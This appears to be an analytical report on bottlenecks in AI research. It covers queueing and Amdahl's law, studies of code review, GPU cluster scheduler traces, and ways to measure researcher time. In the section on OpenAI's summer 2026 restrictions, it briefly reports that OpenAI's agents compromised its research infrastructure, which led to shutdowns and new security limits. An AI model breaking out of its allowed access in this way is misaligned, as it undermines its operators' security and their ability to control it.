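| 2 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 6 hours | 37.5 hours |
| 3.5 | 14 hours | Grows without limit |
| 3.8 | 38 hours | Grows without limit |

At three results a day, the extra half hour makes the wait six times as long. An agent that wrote a good reminder of each experiment could save most of that time, even if it did none of the analysis.

### Amdahl's law

People often make the case for a human bottleneck with Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program soon limits the gain. In general,

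speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

where *f* is the share of the original time that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose AI assistance lets researchers do half of their 24 hours of work in the 72-hour experiment ten times faster, and the waits don't change. Those 12 hours shrink to 1.2, and the cycle falls to about 61 hours. Here *f* is one-sixth and *s* is 10, so the speedup is 1.18. If the 12 hours disappeared, the cycle would still take 60 hours, a speedup of 1.2. Even removing all 24 hours of researcher time would give a speedup of only 1.5.

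The law gives a larger gain for hands-on time. Making the five hours of attention before submission ten times faster cuts the total from 7.5 hours to 3, so the same people could handle 2.5 times as many experiments. Analysis would then take up two-thirds of their working time, up from about a quarter. An even faster coding assistant would add little, because the gain would only reach threefold if preparation took no time.

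Amdahl's law assumes the other parts of the process stay fixed, but in queueing theory they can grow. With 30 streams on ten full slots, the 10.8 hours saved per experiment would become queue wait, and doubling the number of streams as well would double the cycle. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part never makes the total longer. The law is accurate for a group with spare GPUs and spare attention, but it overestimates the speedup for a group that responds to faster preparation by starting more experiments.

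An AI assistant can also shorten the other parts, for example by preventing a failed submission, and a calculation based only on coding hours saved would leave that out.

### Reports from AI companies

Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code, which it describes as a case of Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its employees also come up with more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Anthropic didn't publish how long code waits for review, so readers can't tell how much the bottleneck slows its work.

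OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that its researchers gave them between January and July 2026. It grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose over that period, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

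An intervention may take only a minute, so this doesn't show that agents use up much of the researchers' time. Interventions could matter more for cycle time. If an agent is equally likely to need help at any hour, and the researcher is at work for eight hours in every 24, she is away two times out of three, and the agent then waits eight hours on average. The expected delay per intervention is therefore about 5.3 hours, roughly as long as a person would have taken to do the whole task. The real delay is probably shorter, because researchers start many tasks in the morning and the agents get stuck while they are still at work. OpenAI gives no figures for this delay.

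### What happened to code review at one company

Outside researchers have measured a human bottleneck more closely in ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the main version. The company provided records of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of the developers' use of AI tools.

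Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. This increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change from earlier months with that of developers whose AI use didn't change at the same time. Their main estimate is that AI use led to 1.46 times as many pull requests. Even this may be off, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily, and two other methods gave an average gain from adoption of only 14% to 18%.

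Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because there were more pull requests, the number with such a comment still rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

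The amount of careful review per person therefore barely changed, as expected from the queueing argument. But output still grew beyond what reviewers could check carefully, because the company let much of the extra code through with less human attention. People can shorten their queue by doing each piece of work less thoroughly, but a cluster job needs the same GPU-hours however many others are waiting. So a human bottleneck may lead to worse checking rather than a longer wait.

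After the goal was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The labelled pull requests may have contained harder changes, so this correlation doesn't show that AI authorship caused the delay.

It is less clear whether the lighter checking did any harm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more.

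### From written code to released software

If people are the bottleneck, gains in writing code should lead to smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining public activity on the site with Microsoft's internal records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the later year may have been using it privately.

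Developers who used autocomplete made about 40% more commits (saved sets of changes). The increase was 140% for those who also used agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% for those who added agents that work independently. But these developers contributed to only about 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which is a *ρ* of −3 in the earlier notation. Epoch AI has used −0.4 for compute and labour. On Demirer and colleagues' estimate, extra code is of little use without the human effort to review and release it.

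The results could also arise because developers pack more changes into each release, or because AI tools make smaller and more frequent commits. The working paper has not gone through peer review, and most of its data come from public projects. Some of the limit may also lie outside the developers' teams. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in use of new apps in the first three months.

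### How far this carries over to research

Research code needs review too, so a review backlog would delay an experiment before it is submitted to the cluster, much as it delays a new feature in a software company. Results are analysed after the jobs have run, so a full cluster limits how many there are to analyse. Ordinary software takes little compute to run, so nearly everything that AI systems write soon reaches a reviewer. Ten slots running 24-hour jobs deliver ten results a day. At two hours each, these take 20 hours to analyse, or the working time of two and a half people.

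If each job took two hours instead, the same slots would deliver 120 results a day, and analysing them at the same pace would take 30 people. The software studies are therefore a better guide to small, quick experiments than to large training runs. Shortening jobs with AI assistance is the main way to raise output on a full cluster, but it would also mean that analysis became the limit sooner. People could delay this by reading related results together, since twenty runs that differ in one setting may fit on a single chart.

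Mistakes are also harder to notice in research. When someone merges faulty code, a test may fail or users may complain, and the developer can undo the change. A researcher who mistakes noise for an improvement gets no such warning and may base her next five experiments on it. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, which is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. A research group probably has less room than He's company to clear a backlog by looking less carefully, but it may be just as tempted.

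### When AI does the analysis

Analysis needn't stay human work, though. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code before anyone merges it. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, all of which had got past its engineers. But Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and each one takes somebody's time to dismiss. Finding bugs is also a different task from deciding whether a result is real and what to do about it.

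Anthropic's test of next-step choices comes closer to that decision. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

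These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, so a model could win without especially good judgement. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, partly to check whether the judge was biased, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won at that rate, its suggestions would be judged better more often than not only if researchers chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. A researcher doesn't know at the time whether her choice is a good one. The test is good evidence that models could give a useful second opinion, but it only weakly supports letting them decide alone.

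For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed peer reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. A laboratory that had three copies of a model check each result would therefore get fewer than three independent checks.

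*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In it, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful. Another question found that 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. These are opinions about reviews of finished papers, which are easier to follow than a folder of raw results. The responses suggest that AI reviews can save human reviewers some work without replacing them.

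### What careless analysis costs

Faster analysis that makes more mistakes can still be worthwhile, depending on what limits the group. Suppose careful analysis takes two hours and leads to the wrong decision 5% of the time, while a quick look at an AI summary takes 12 minutes and leads to the wrong one 15% of the time. Each wrong decision sets off three wasted runs before anyone notices. Careful analysis then wastes 0.15 runs for every useful one, and quick analysis wastes 0.45. With ten slots and 24-hour jobs:

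| People analysing results | Useful runs per day, careful analysis | Useful runs per day, quick analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Three | 8.7 | 6.9 |

One person can carefully analyse only four results a day, so six slots stand idle. Quick analysis fills them and doubles useful output despite the extra mistakes. Three people can already keep up with the cluster through careful analysis, so quick analysis only adds mistakes and reduces their useful output by about a fifth. A group that adopted AI summaries while it was short of analysts might be better off reading more carefully once it had hired more.

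The group could also use both methods. Suppose a fifth of the results lead to 80% of the follow-up runs. If one person reads those carefully and takes a quick look at the rest, each result takes about 34 minutes on average. She can keep up with all ten slots, and the group gets 8.3 useful runs a day, nearly as many as with three people reading everything carefully. This works only if she can tell beforehand which results will lead to many runs, which is easier when the next step is a large job.

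The calculation counts only mistakes that start unnecessary runs. Someone who reads too quickly may also drop an idea that would have worked. That mistake uses no GPU time, so it would never appear in the cluster's records.

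## How busy research clusters are, and why jobs wait

People disagree about how busy research clusters are, and neither side offers many measurements. Those who think faster researchers only lengthen the queue assume that the clusters are full, so more submissions add waiting but no output. Those who expect AI assistance to raise output just by saving hands-on time assume that GPUs sit idle because nobody has a job ready for them.

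A cluster's occupancy is a poor guide to how long its jobs wait. Several companies and laboratories have published their scheduler logs, which record when each job starts and finishes. In one cluster, 93% of the GPUs were taken and jobs hardly waited. In another, about half of the best GPUs were free, yet one job in ten waited nearly four hours for them.

### Job records from five clusters

The largest and most recent record comes from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers six months of 2025 on ASI, a cluster of 155,410 GPUs shared by users in 81 departments. Jobs held 93% of the GPUs on average, but the median task started one second after submission, and 90% of high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds.

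Priorities explain much of this. Low-priority jobs run at a discount, and the scheduler evicts them when a high-priority job needs their GPUs. High-priority jobs held only 68% of capacity, so nearly a third of the cluster was effectively free for a new one. The size of the pool also shortens waits, as the square-root rule predicts. No department can request more than its quota, so a researcher whose department has used it up must wait for a colleague's job to end before she submits hers. The log may then show a one-second wait for a job that was ready the day before.

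ASI is also only partly a research cluster. More than half of its workload is serving live user requests, and about a fifth is training. Model evaluation and data generation, which most resemble small experiments, run almost entirely at low priority, and Li and colleagues don't report wait times for low-priority tasks separately. Their data exclude the initial training of the largest models, which usually runs on dedicated clusters.

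Four older records come from much smaller clusters. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) follows 96,260 jobs on Philly, a Microsoft cluster where product groups trained models for tasks such as recognising images and speech. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) covers 3.36 million jobs on Helios, which belongs to the Chinese AI company SenseTime. About half of those jobs used no GPU. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues) describes PAI, an Alibaba platform that mixes training with serving. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Acme, where Shanghai AI Laboratory develops language models.

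| Cluster and period | GPUs | Run time | Queue wait | How busy | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly, Oct–Dec 2017 | 2,490 | Median 26 minutes; one in ten over 25 hours | In one large team's queue, 10% of one-GPU jobs and 25% of jobs with more than four GPUs waited at least 10 minutes | GPUs in use were active 52% of the time | 17% of jobs, 18% of GPU time |
| Helios, Apr–Sep 2020 | 6,416 | Mean 1.8 hours | – | – | 9% of GPU time |
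| PAI, Jul–Aug 2020 | 6,742 | Median 23 minutes; one in ten over 4.5 hours | One in ten waited over 19 minutes with one GPU, over 2.3 hours with more | Median task used 4% of one GPU | – |
| Acme, Mar–Aug 2023 | 4,704 | Median 2 minutes | Longest for small evaluation jobs | Median activity of the arithmetic units about 40% | About 40% of jobs, 10% of GPU time |
| ASI, six months of 2025 | 155,410 | Median 5 hours | Median 1 second; one in ten high-priority tasks over 101 seconds | 93% of GPUs allocated | – |

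The columns aren't perfectly comparable, since some clusters count whole jobs and others count the separate tasks inside a job. ASI's run times are long partly because they include programs that stay running to answer users, and Acme's are short because most of its jobs are quick evaluations.

Most jobs in the table waited very little, but the few long waits raise the average a lot. If nine jobs in ten wait one minute and the tenth waits ten hours, the median wait is one minute and the mean is about an hour. Little's law and every cycle time calculated so far use the mean, but the published figures are mostly medians and percentiles.

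The 24-hour wait in the duplicate-text experiment would be unusual on Philly or ASI, but short for a multi-GPU job on the cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, where the median wait for such jobs was 2 days. Queue wait varies too much between organisations to say in general whether it is a large part of cycle time.

### Why jobs wait while GPUs stand idle

A training job on many GPUs splits its examples among them, and the GPUs exchange results after each step before continuing. A job that needs 64 GPUs therefore can't start when only 60 are free. About 85% of the task instances on PAI had to start together with others, and a fifth of those needed more than 100 GPUs at once.

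Backfilling smaller jobs while a large one waited usually didn't delay the large one further on Philly. In 85% of cases where a smaller job overtook one that needed five or more GPUs, the smaller job used idle GPUs without delaying the larger one.

A job's GPUs should also be close together. GPUs in the same machine exchange data fastest, followed by those in machines on the same part of the network. Jeon and colleagues trained a standard image recognition model on two GPUs and processed 114.8 images a second when both were in one machine, and 98.0 when they were in separate machines. When other jobs ran on the same two machines, the speed fell to 75.6.

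At these speeds, a job that takes 24 hours in one machine takes 28 hours across two, and 36 hours across two with busy neighbours. Waiting for two GPUs in the same machine therefore shortens the cycle if the wait is less than 4 hours, or less than 12 hours if the alternative is two machines with busy neighbours. A manager who looked only at queue waits would start every job wherever it fitted, which could lengthen the average cycle.

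Philly's scheduler first looked for GPUs that were close together, spending two or three minutes on each attempt to collect them. If it failed, it released the ones it had and tried again two minutes later. After a fixed number of attempts, it accepted GPUs further apart. Large jobs that ended up on 16 machines started much sooner than those that ran on two or four.

GPUs that are close together are scarce because small jobs leave gaps all over a cluster. If each of ten 8-GPU machines has two GPUs free, 20 GPUs are idle but an 8-GPU job can't run on any single machine. Operators call this fragmentation. When two-thirds of Philly's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of its machines were completely empty. For jobs that used at least two GPUs and ran for at least a minute, Jeon and colleagues attribute about 80% of the waiting time to fragmentation and the rest to teams having used up their share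 of the cluster. Fragmentation caused 59% of the delays for jobs with two to four GPUs and 98% for jobs with more than eight.

Eight years later, ASI had the same problem. Li and colleagues found that 5% of its idle GPUs couldn't serve a request for one GPU and eight CPU cores (ordinary processors, which prepare the data). For a request for eight GPUs and 128 cores, the share was 28%, mostly because the machines with free GPUs had too few free cores.

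Jobs that span many machines are the hardest to place. ASI had enough idle H20s, a recent Nvidia chip, to start 32 jobs of 128 GPUs each, but only 17 if each job had to keep all its GPUs on one network switch. For 256-GPU jobs, the same requirement cut the number from 15 to 4. For the older A100, the cluster had room for eight 128-GPU jobs, but no single switch had room for one. Users have good reason to ask for a single switch, because it raised the speed at which GPUs exchange results by 27%.

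Users also restrict which GPUs their jobs can run on. More than 99% of ASI's jobs required one particular type of GPU, compared with 6% of tasks on PAI. This divides a large pool into a dozen or so smaller ones with different loads. High-priority jobs held 87% of the A10s, an Nvidia chip that mostly runs older kinds of model, and 43% of the XPU-As, which come from another manufacturer. A researcher might wait for a popular chip while XPU-As sit idle, because her code would run slowly on them or not at all. Faster software can shorten a queue without new chips. After Alibaba wrote faster software for the XPU-A, high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many.

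Quotas reserve capacity for groups that don't always use it. SenseTime divided Helios into 105 virtual clusters, each with its own machines and queue, and a group couldn't borrow another's idle machines. PAI reserved its high-end GPUs for the few tasks that needed them. Jobs held only 49% of the GPUs in its high-end machines, compared with over 70% in its low-end ones. Yet the median task on its V100s, the high-end chips, waited 113 seconds, and one in ten waited more than 3.8 hours. On the oldest chips, the median wait was 11 seconds, and one in ten tasks waited more than 6 minutes.

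Reserving some expensive GPUs left them idle but kept them free for important jobs, so it wasn't necessarily bad management. Weng and colleagues found that the reservations cut the average wait by 68% for the demanding tasks and 45% for all tasks.

Some waiting comes from poor packing of jobs onto machines, though, and better packing can reduce it. Alibaba regularly moves running jobs onto fewer machines to free up whole machines. In a replay of two months of records, this cut the number of partly filled machines by about 20%.

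A cluster can have no room for large jobs but still have room for small ones. An AI assistant that produced many one-GPU experiments could raise output on such a cluster by using the idle GPUs, while one that produced more 128-GPU experiments would only lengthen the queue. Job size is missing from both the argument that clusters are full and the argument that GPUs sit idle.

### Large jobs and small jobs

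Large jobs usually wait longer, as the figures for PAI and Philly in the table show. On Acme, the smallest jobs waited longest.

The laboratory had reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining, the long initial training of a language model on huge amounts of text. Evaluations, which test a partly trained model on a set of questions, came in batches at low priority and shared the remaining GPUs. In one of Acme's two clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0%.

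That arrangement is bad for cycle time, because a researcher can't decide anything about a training run until the evaluation comes back. It may also be unnecessary. The cluster had 2,416 GPUs, and 0.8% of that is about 19. Reserving perhaps a hundred GPUs for evaluations would have left room for bursts and taken about 4% of the cluster from pretraining. The laboratory also shortened the evaluations themselves. One that tested a model's programming ability left the GPU idle for 29.5% of its run time while it loaded the model and prepared data, and for another 19% while it checked the answers. Moving those steps off the GPU and spreading the work more evenly let batches of evaluations finish up to 1.8 times as fast.

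The same wait also takes up a larger share of a short job's total time. About 9% of the shorter half of PAI's task instances spent more than half of their time at the cluster waiting, compared with 3% of the longer half. One remedy is to run short jobs first, which doesn't require users to say how long their jobs will take. On PAI, 65% of tasks ran at least five times during the two months, so Weng and colleagues could predict most run times from earlier runs. In their simulations, running the tasks with the shortest predicted times first cut the average time from submission to finish by more than 63%. Hu and colleagues tried a similar method on Helios and reduced the average by a factor of up to 6.5.

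Both results come from simulations on past job records. If users knew that short jobs went first, they might split long jobs into pieces, and the simulations can't show how much of the gain would remain. This uncertainty could matter more with agents, since they can submit many small checks for every large run.

### GPUs held and GPUs working

The scheduler tracks how many GPUs a job requested, but not how the job uses them. *The problem nobody talks about* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gives the example of a job that requests four GPUs and keeps all four even if it uses them only 20% of the time. The utilisation in the formulas so far is the share of slots that jobs hold, which is the right measure for calculating queue waits. It doesn't measure how much computing the GPUs do while jobs hold them, which affects run time.

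The usual measure of GPU utilization can be misleading. Jeon and colleagues explain that it counts a chip as active whenever any of its many processors is working, so it gives an upper limit on how much of the chip is in use. By this measure, Philly's GPUs were active 52% of the time while jobs held them. The figure was 40% for jobs with 16 GPUs and 29% for those spread over eight machines. Acme's two clusters have medians of 97% and 99% on the same measure, but a finer one that tracks the arithmetic units gives about 40%.

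These figures make it more believable that faster code can save GPU time, although no program keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time. CPU shortages, slow storage and the exchange of results between GPUs all keep GPUs waiting. On PAI the main problem was that GPUs waited for CPUs to prepare data, which faster training code alone would not fix.

GPUs can also be busy with work that nobody will use. On Philly, 69% of jobs finished normally and used 45% of the GPU time. Users stopped 14% of jobs early, and these used 38% of the GPU time. The other 17% failed and used 18%. On Acme, about 40% of jobs failed but used only 10% of the GPU time, while the roughly 7% that users cancelled used over 60%.

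Some cancelled jobs are a useful part of research. Researchers often start several versions of an experiment and stop the ones that look worst. On Acme, people also paused long training runs to change a setting, then continued from the last saved point. They lost only the time since that save, plus any hours when a stuck job held its GPUs before somebody noticed.

The share of GPU time used by failed jobs limits how much an assistant could gain by catching broken jobs. If failures use 10% of the GPU time, as on Acme, preventing all of them would raise output by about 11%. The same calculation gives about 22% for Philly. Hu and colleagues, using the same Philly records, put the failed share at over a third, so the estimated gain depends a good deal on how one classifies the jobs.

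Most failures come from mistakes in code or settings and happen early, so they waste more time in repeat queuing than on GPUs. On Acme, jobs that couldn't find a file typically failed within half a minute. Philly retried failed jobs automatically, but this didn't help when the mistake was in the code. Jeon and colleagues recommended testing each new job on a small separate pool first. Hardware faults caused only 11% of the failures on Acme but accounted for 82% of the GPU time spent on failed jobs, because they struck long runs on hundreds of GPUs. An assistant that checks code before submission would prevent few hardware faults.

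Philly's jobs also tended to keep training long after they had nearly reached their best result. About 2,500 of them logged their training error throughout, and three-quarters of those that finished came within 0.1% of their best result after 40% of the planned training. The last 0.1% took 62% of the GPU time on average. Stopping early would free a lot of capacity if that difference doesn't matter. But two versions of a model sometimes differ by about that little, and researchers who stopped early might then pick the wrong one.

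### Research capacity that changes by the hour

The number of GPUs available for research can vary during the day. Runway, a company that makes video generation models, uses some of its GPUs to serve customers and others for research. Customer demand peaks at about 9:00 in New York and is lowest at about 20:00, when it can be less than half the peak. According to Runway's *Borrowing the Night* (2026), a program moves machines from serving to research as demand falls and returns them before the morning. Each move takes 20 to 60 minutes, so the program follows a schedule for five parts of the week instead of reacting continuously to demand.

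When the borrowed machines are returned, the program stops any research jobs running on them. The jobs go back to the queue and continue from their last saved point if they have one.

Suppose a group has 10 slots of its own and borrows 10 more for 12 hours every night, and 30 streams keep the queue full of 24-hour jobs. If moving the machines takes an hour at the start and end of each loan, and each eviction wipes out two hours of unsaved work, each borrowed slot does 8 hours of useful work a night. Output rises from 10 jobs a day to 13.3. If the jobs can't save their progress, none of them finishes on a borrowed slot and output stays at 10. In that case, an assistant that added the code for saving and resuming would raise the group's output by 3.3 jobs a day.

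The extra capacity also comes when people submit few jobs, so to use it, researchers would need to queue enough jobs in the evening or let agents submit more overnight.

Runway lends GPUs within its research cluster too. In *No Idle GPUs*, Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) explain that each team has a reserved quota, and interruptible jobs from a shared queue can run on whatever GPUs the teams leave unused. In their example, three teams have 152 GPUs between them and use 88, so the shared queue can use the other 64. When a team wants its GPUs back, the system stops enough of the shared queue's jobs to make room, which can take 20 to 30 minutes. They report that this raised utilisation by more than 20 percentage points, but they don't give the starting level or the effect on queue waits.

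Alibaba does much the same on ASI. Users can mark a high-priority task as on standby in return for a rebate, and the scheduler gives the task's GPUs to low-priority jobs until the user wants them back. This frees up to 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and other jobs use about 90% of them on average.

### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

No public trace comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The closest thing is a short account, in OpenAI's report on research acceleration, of what happened to its GPUs the two times it restricted their use. Both restrictions affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it did.

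On August 7, OpenAI limited its newest model, Astra, to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

The 17.2% rise in GPUs allocated to the other models made up for 85% of the 59.2% fall in Astra's allocation, so the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra. Total allocation therefore fell by only about 2%.

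New users took up the GPUs within a week, as we would expect if other jobs were already waiting or if researchers could quickly turn ideas into jobs. This is the best public evidence that a leading developer has more work for GPUs than its GPUs can handle, and it supports the view that compute limits its research.

The new jobs were ones that researchers had not been running the week before, and they may have been much less valuable than the Astra work. People tend to find something to run on free GPUs, even if it's just a larger version of an experiment that would have done fine at the old size. Some of the increase may also have come from teams still recovering from a much bigger disruption in July.

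On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used in training. It restored the service with strict new limits. Compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Until August 6, most Astra-class runs were tests of the new safety and security measures.

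Part of the July drop came from a decision not to train, so that part isn't evidence of a bottleneck. The rest shows that even a company with plenty of uses for GPUs can be unable to use them when its tools stop working. In the closed-loop model, 30 streams keep 10 slots full as long as researcher time is below 48 hours per experiment. If rebuilding a workflow raised that time to a week, output would fall from 10 experiments a day to 3.75, and more than six slots would be idle. OpenAI's GPUs may still have been busy, because the figures cover only reinforcement learning and other work may have taken over the capacity.

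July and August probably differed because the August restriction let researchers move to another model and keep their methods, while the July restriction stopped the methods from working. People had to repair them before they could use the GPUs again, so fast coding assistants would presumably have helped more in July.

OpenAI does not report queue waits, utilisation or failure rates for either period, and for August it compares a single week with the one before. Fortune (2026) still called the report "unusually granular". Of the five traces, Acme's comes closest to showing how a laboratory develops language models, but it ends in August 2023, before AI agents could submit many of the jobs.

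## How to tell from a developer's own records which part AI has shortened

A developer can find out from its own records alone how AI assistance has affected its research. It needs the scheduler's log, a record of when people began and ended their part of each experiment, and a way to join the two.

### Joining the scheduler's log to people's records

An experiment number can link the records. The researcher creates it when she writes down her hypothesis and attaches it to every job she submits for that experiment, or has an agent do so.

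| Event | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|
| She writes down the hypothesis | The new entry in the team's experiment tracker |
| A job joins the queue, starts and finishes | The scheduler's log |
| Someone first opens the result | The log of the results page |
| She records her decision | The closed entry in the tracker |

Each hour of the cycle then counts as run time if any of the experiment's jobs is running, queue wait if none is running but at least one is queued, and researcher time otherwise. Researcher time divides into preparation, the time a finished result sits unread, and analysis.

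Researcher time is whatever remains after subtracting queue wait and run time, so any job missing from the records is counted as researcher time. By default, *sacct*, the command that reads Slurm's log, lists only the latest attempt of a job that lost its GPUs and went back to the queue. If a job waits 10 hours, runs for 6, loses its GPUs, waits another 5 and then runs for 24, the default list shows 5 hours of waiting and 24 of running. The other 16 hours would be counted as researcher time. An option includes the earlier attempts. Jobs still on hold are also missing, because by default the command lists only jobs that have become eligible to run.

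Slurm measures a job's waiting time from when the job becomes eligible to run, not from when the researcher submits it. If a researcher submits a training job at 18:00 and sets it to start only after her data filter finishes, the filter might finish at 06:00 and the training start at 08:00. Slurm would then report a wait of 2 hours, although the job started 14 hours after submission. Purdue University's cluster records measure the wait from submission and list the eligible time separately. If the filter job has the same experiment number as the training job, the hours it ran count as run time.

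A result can sit unread for different reasons. *Why am I Waiting?* (2022) describes a method for splitting the waiting time in business records into five causes: batching, competition for a busy person, prioritisation, the person's absence, and everything else. A result that arrives at midnight waits because the researcher is asleep, while one that arrives at noon may wait because she is still working through earlier results or because she reads all her results together on Fridays. Of these, only the wait behind earlier results suggests that she has too much to analyse.

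Weekend delays can also look like overload. *Bursty Arrivals, Smooth Sojourns* (2026), a study of pallets in a warehouse, found that a pallet's stay grew roughly in proportion to the activity around it during regular operation, but pallets that stayed over a weekend accumulated time while little was happening. The study recommends more capacity or staff only where activity explains the delay. A research group whose jobs often finish on Friday evening might do better to submit long jobs on Fridays and short ones on Mondays.

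### Checking the result with Little's law

Little's law can expose missing records only if its three averages come from different sources. If a developer calculates all three from the same list of start and end times, they will agree even when half the experiments are missing.

Suppose the joined records show 10 decisions a day and an average cycle time of 3 days, which implies 30 open experiments. If daily counts of open entries in the tracker average 42 over a month, the other 12 are probably experiments that people dropped without closing, or slow ones that haven't finished and so aren't yet included in the average cycle time. The same check works for the queue. Ten experiments a day with a 24-hour wait imply that 10 are waiting, so if hourly snapshots of the scheduler show 15, some jobs probably have no experiment number.

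A short measuring period needs a correction if experiments were already open when it began. Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* that the arrivals must then include whatever was already in the system. Suppose a group starts the week with 30 open experiments and opens 70 more, so 100 were open at some point, or 14.3 for each day of the week. Multiplying 14.3 by the full 3 days that an experiment stays open on average gives 43 open experiments, which is too high. Counting only the days that each experiment was open within the week lowers the average to 2.1, and 14.3 × 2.1 gives the correct figure of 30. *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues* (2020) credits Song-Hee Kim and Ward Whitt with more refined ways to remove this error.

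### Three organisations that all halved researcher time

Suppose three organisations each report that AI assistance has cut researcher time from 24 hours per experiment to 12. They all timed preparation and analysis but left out the hours when a finished result sat unread. Each has ten slots and runs 24-hour jobs.

The first has spare GPUs, with 10 experiments open at a time. The second has a full cluster, with 30 open. The third is short of analysts. It also had 10 open before, but its agents now keep 20 open, and only two people can judge the results. Each of them has six hours a day for analysis and needs two hours per result, so together they can decide on 6 a day. Leaving out randomness, the records would look like this:

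| Before → after | Spare GPUs | Full cluster | Short of analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported researcher time | 24 → 12 hours | 24 → 12 hours | 24 → 12 hours |
| Queue wait | 0 → 0 | 24 → 36 hours | 0 → 0 |
| Run time | 24 → 24 hours | 24 → 24 hours | 24 → 24 hours |
| Time unread | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 44 hours |
| Cycle time | 48 → 36 hours | 72 → 72 hours | 48 → 80 hours |
| Decisions per day | 5 → 6.7 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 6 |
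| Open experiments | 10 → 10 | 30 → 30 | 10 → 20 |
| Slots in use | 5 → 6.7 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 6 |

For the organisation with spare GPUs, the signs are a shorter cycle and higher output with the same number of open experiments. For the full cluster, they are a longer queue wait and unchanged output. Where analysts are short, they are the time results sit unread and the number of finished experiments awaiting a decision, which has risen from none to about 11.

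The scheduler's log doesn't distinguish the organisation with spare GPUs from the one short of analysts, because in both nobody queues and slightly more slots are busy than before. All three organisations look the same if only the researchers' work is timed. The organisation short of analysts could present its figures as a success, because researcher time halved, output rose by a fifth and its agents doubled the number of experiments under way, even though its answers now take 80 hours instead of 48. If the agents had no limit of 20 open experiments and filled the free slots, ten results a day would arrive for people who can handle six, and the backlog of unread results would grow by four a day.

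### How the figures mislead

The medians of the parts of a cycle don't add up to the median of the whole. Take three experiments that each took 48 hours:

| Experiment | Queue wait | Run time | Researcher time | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
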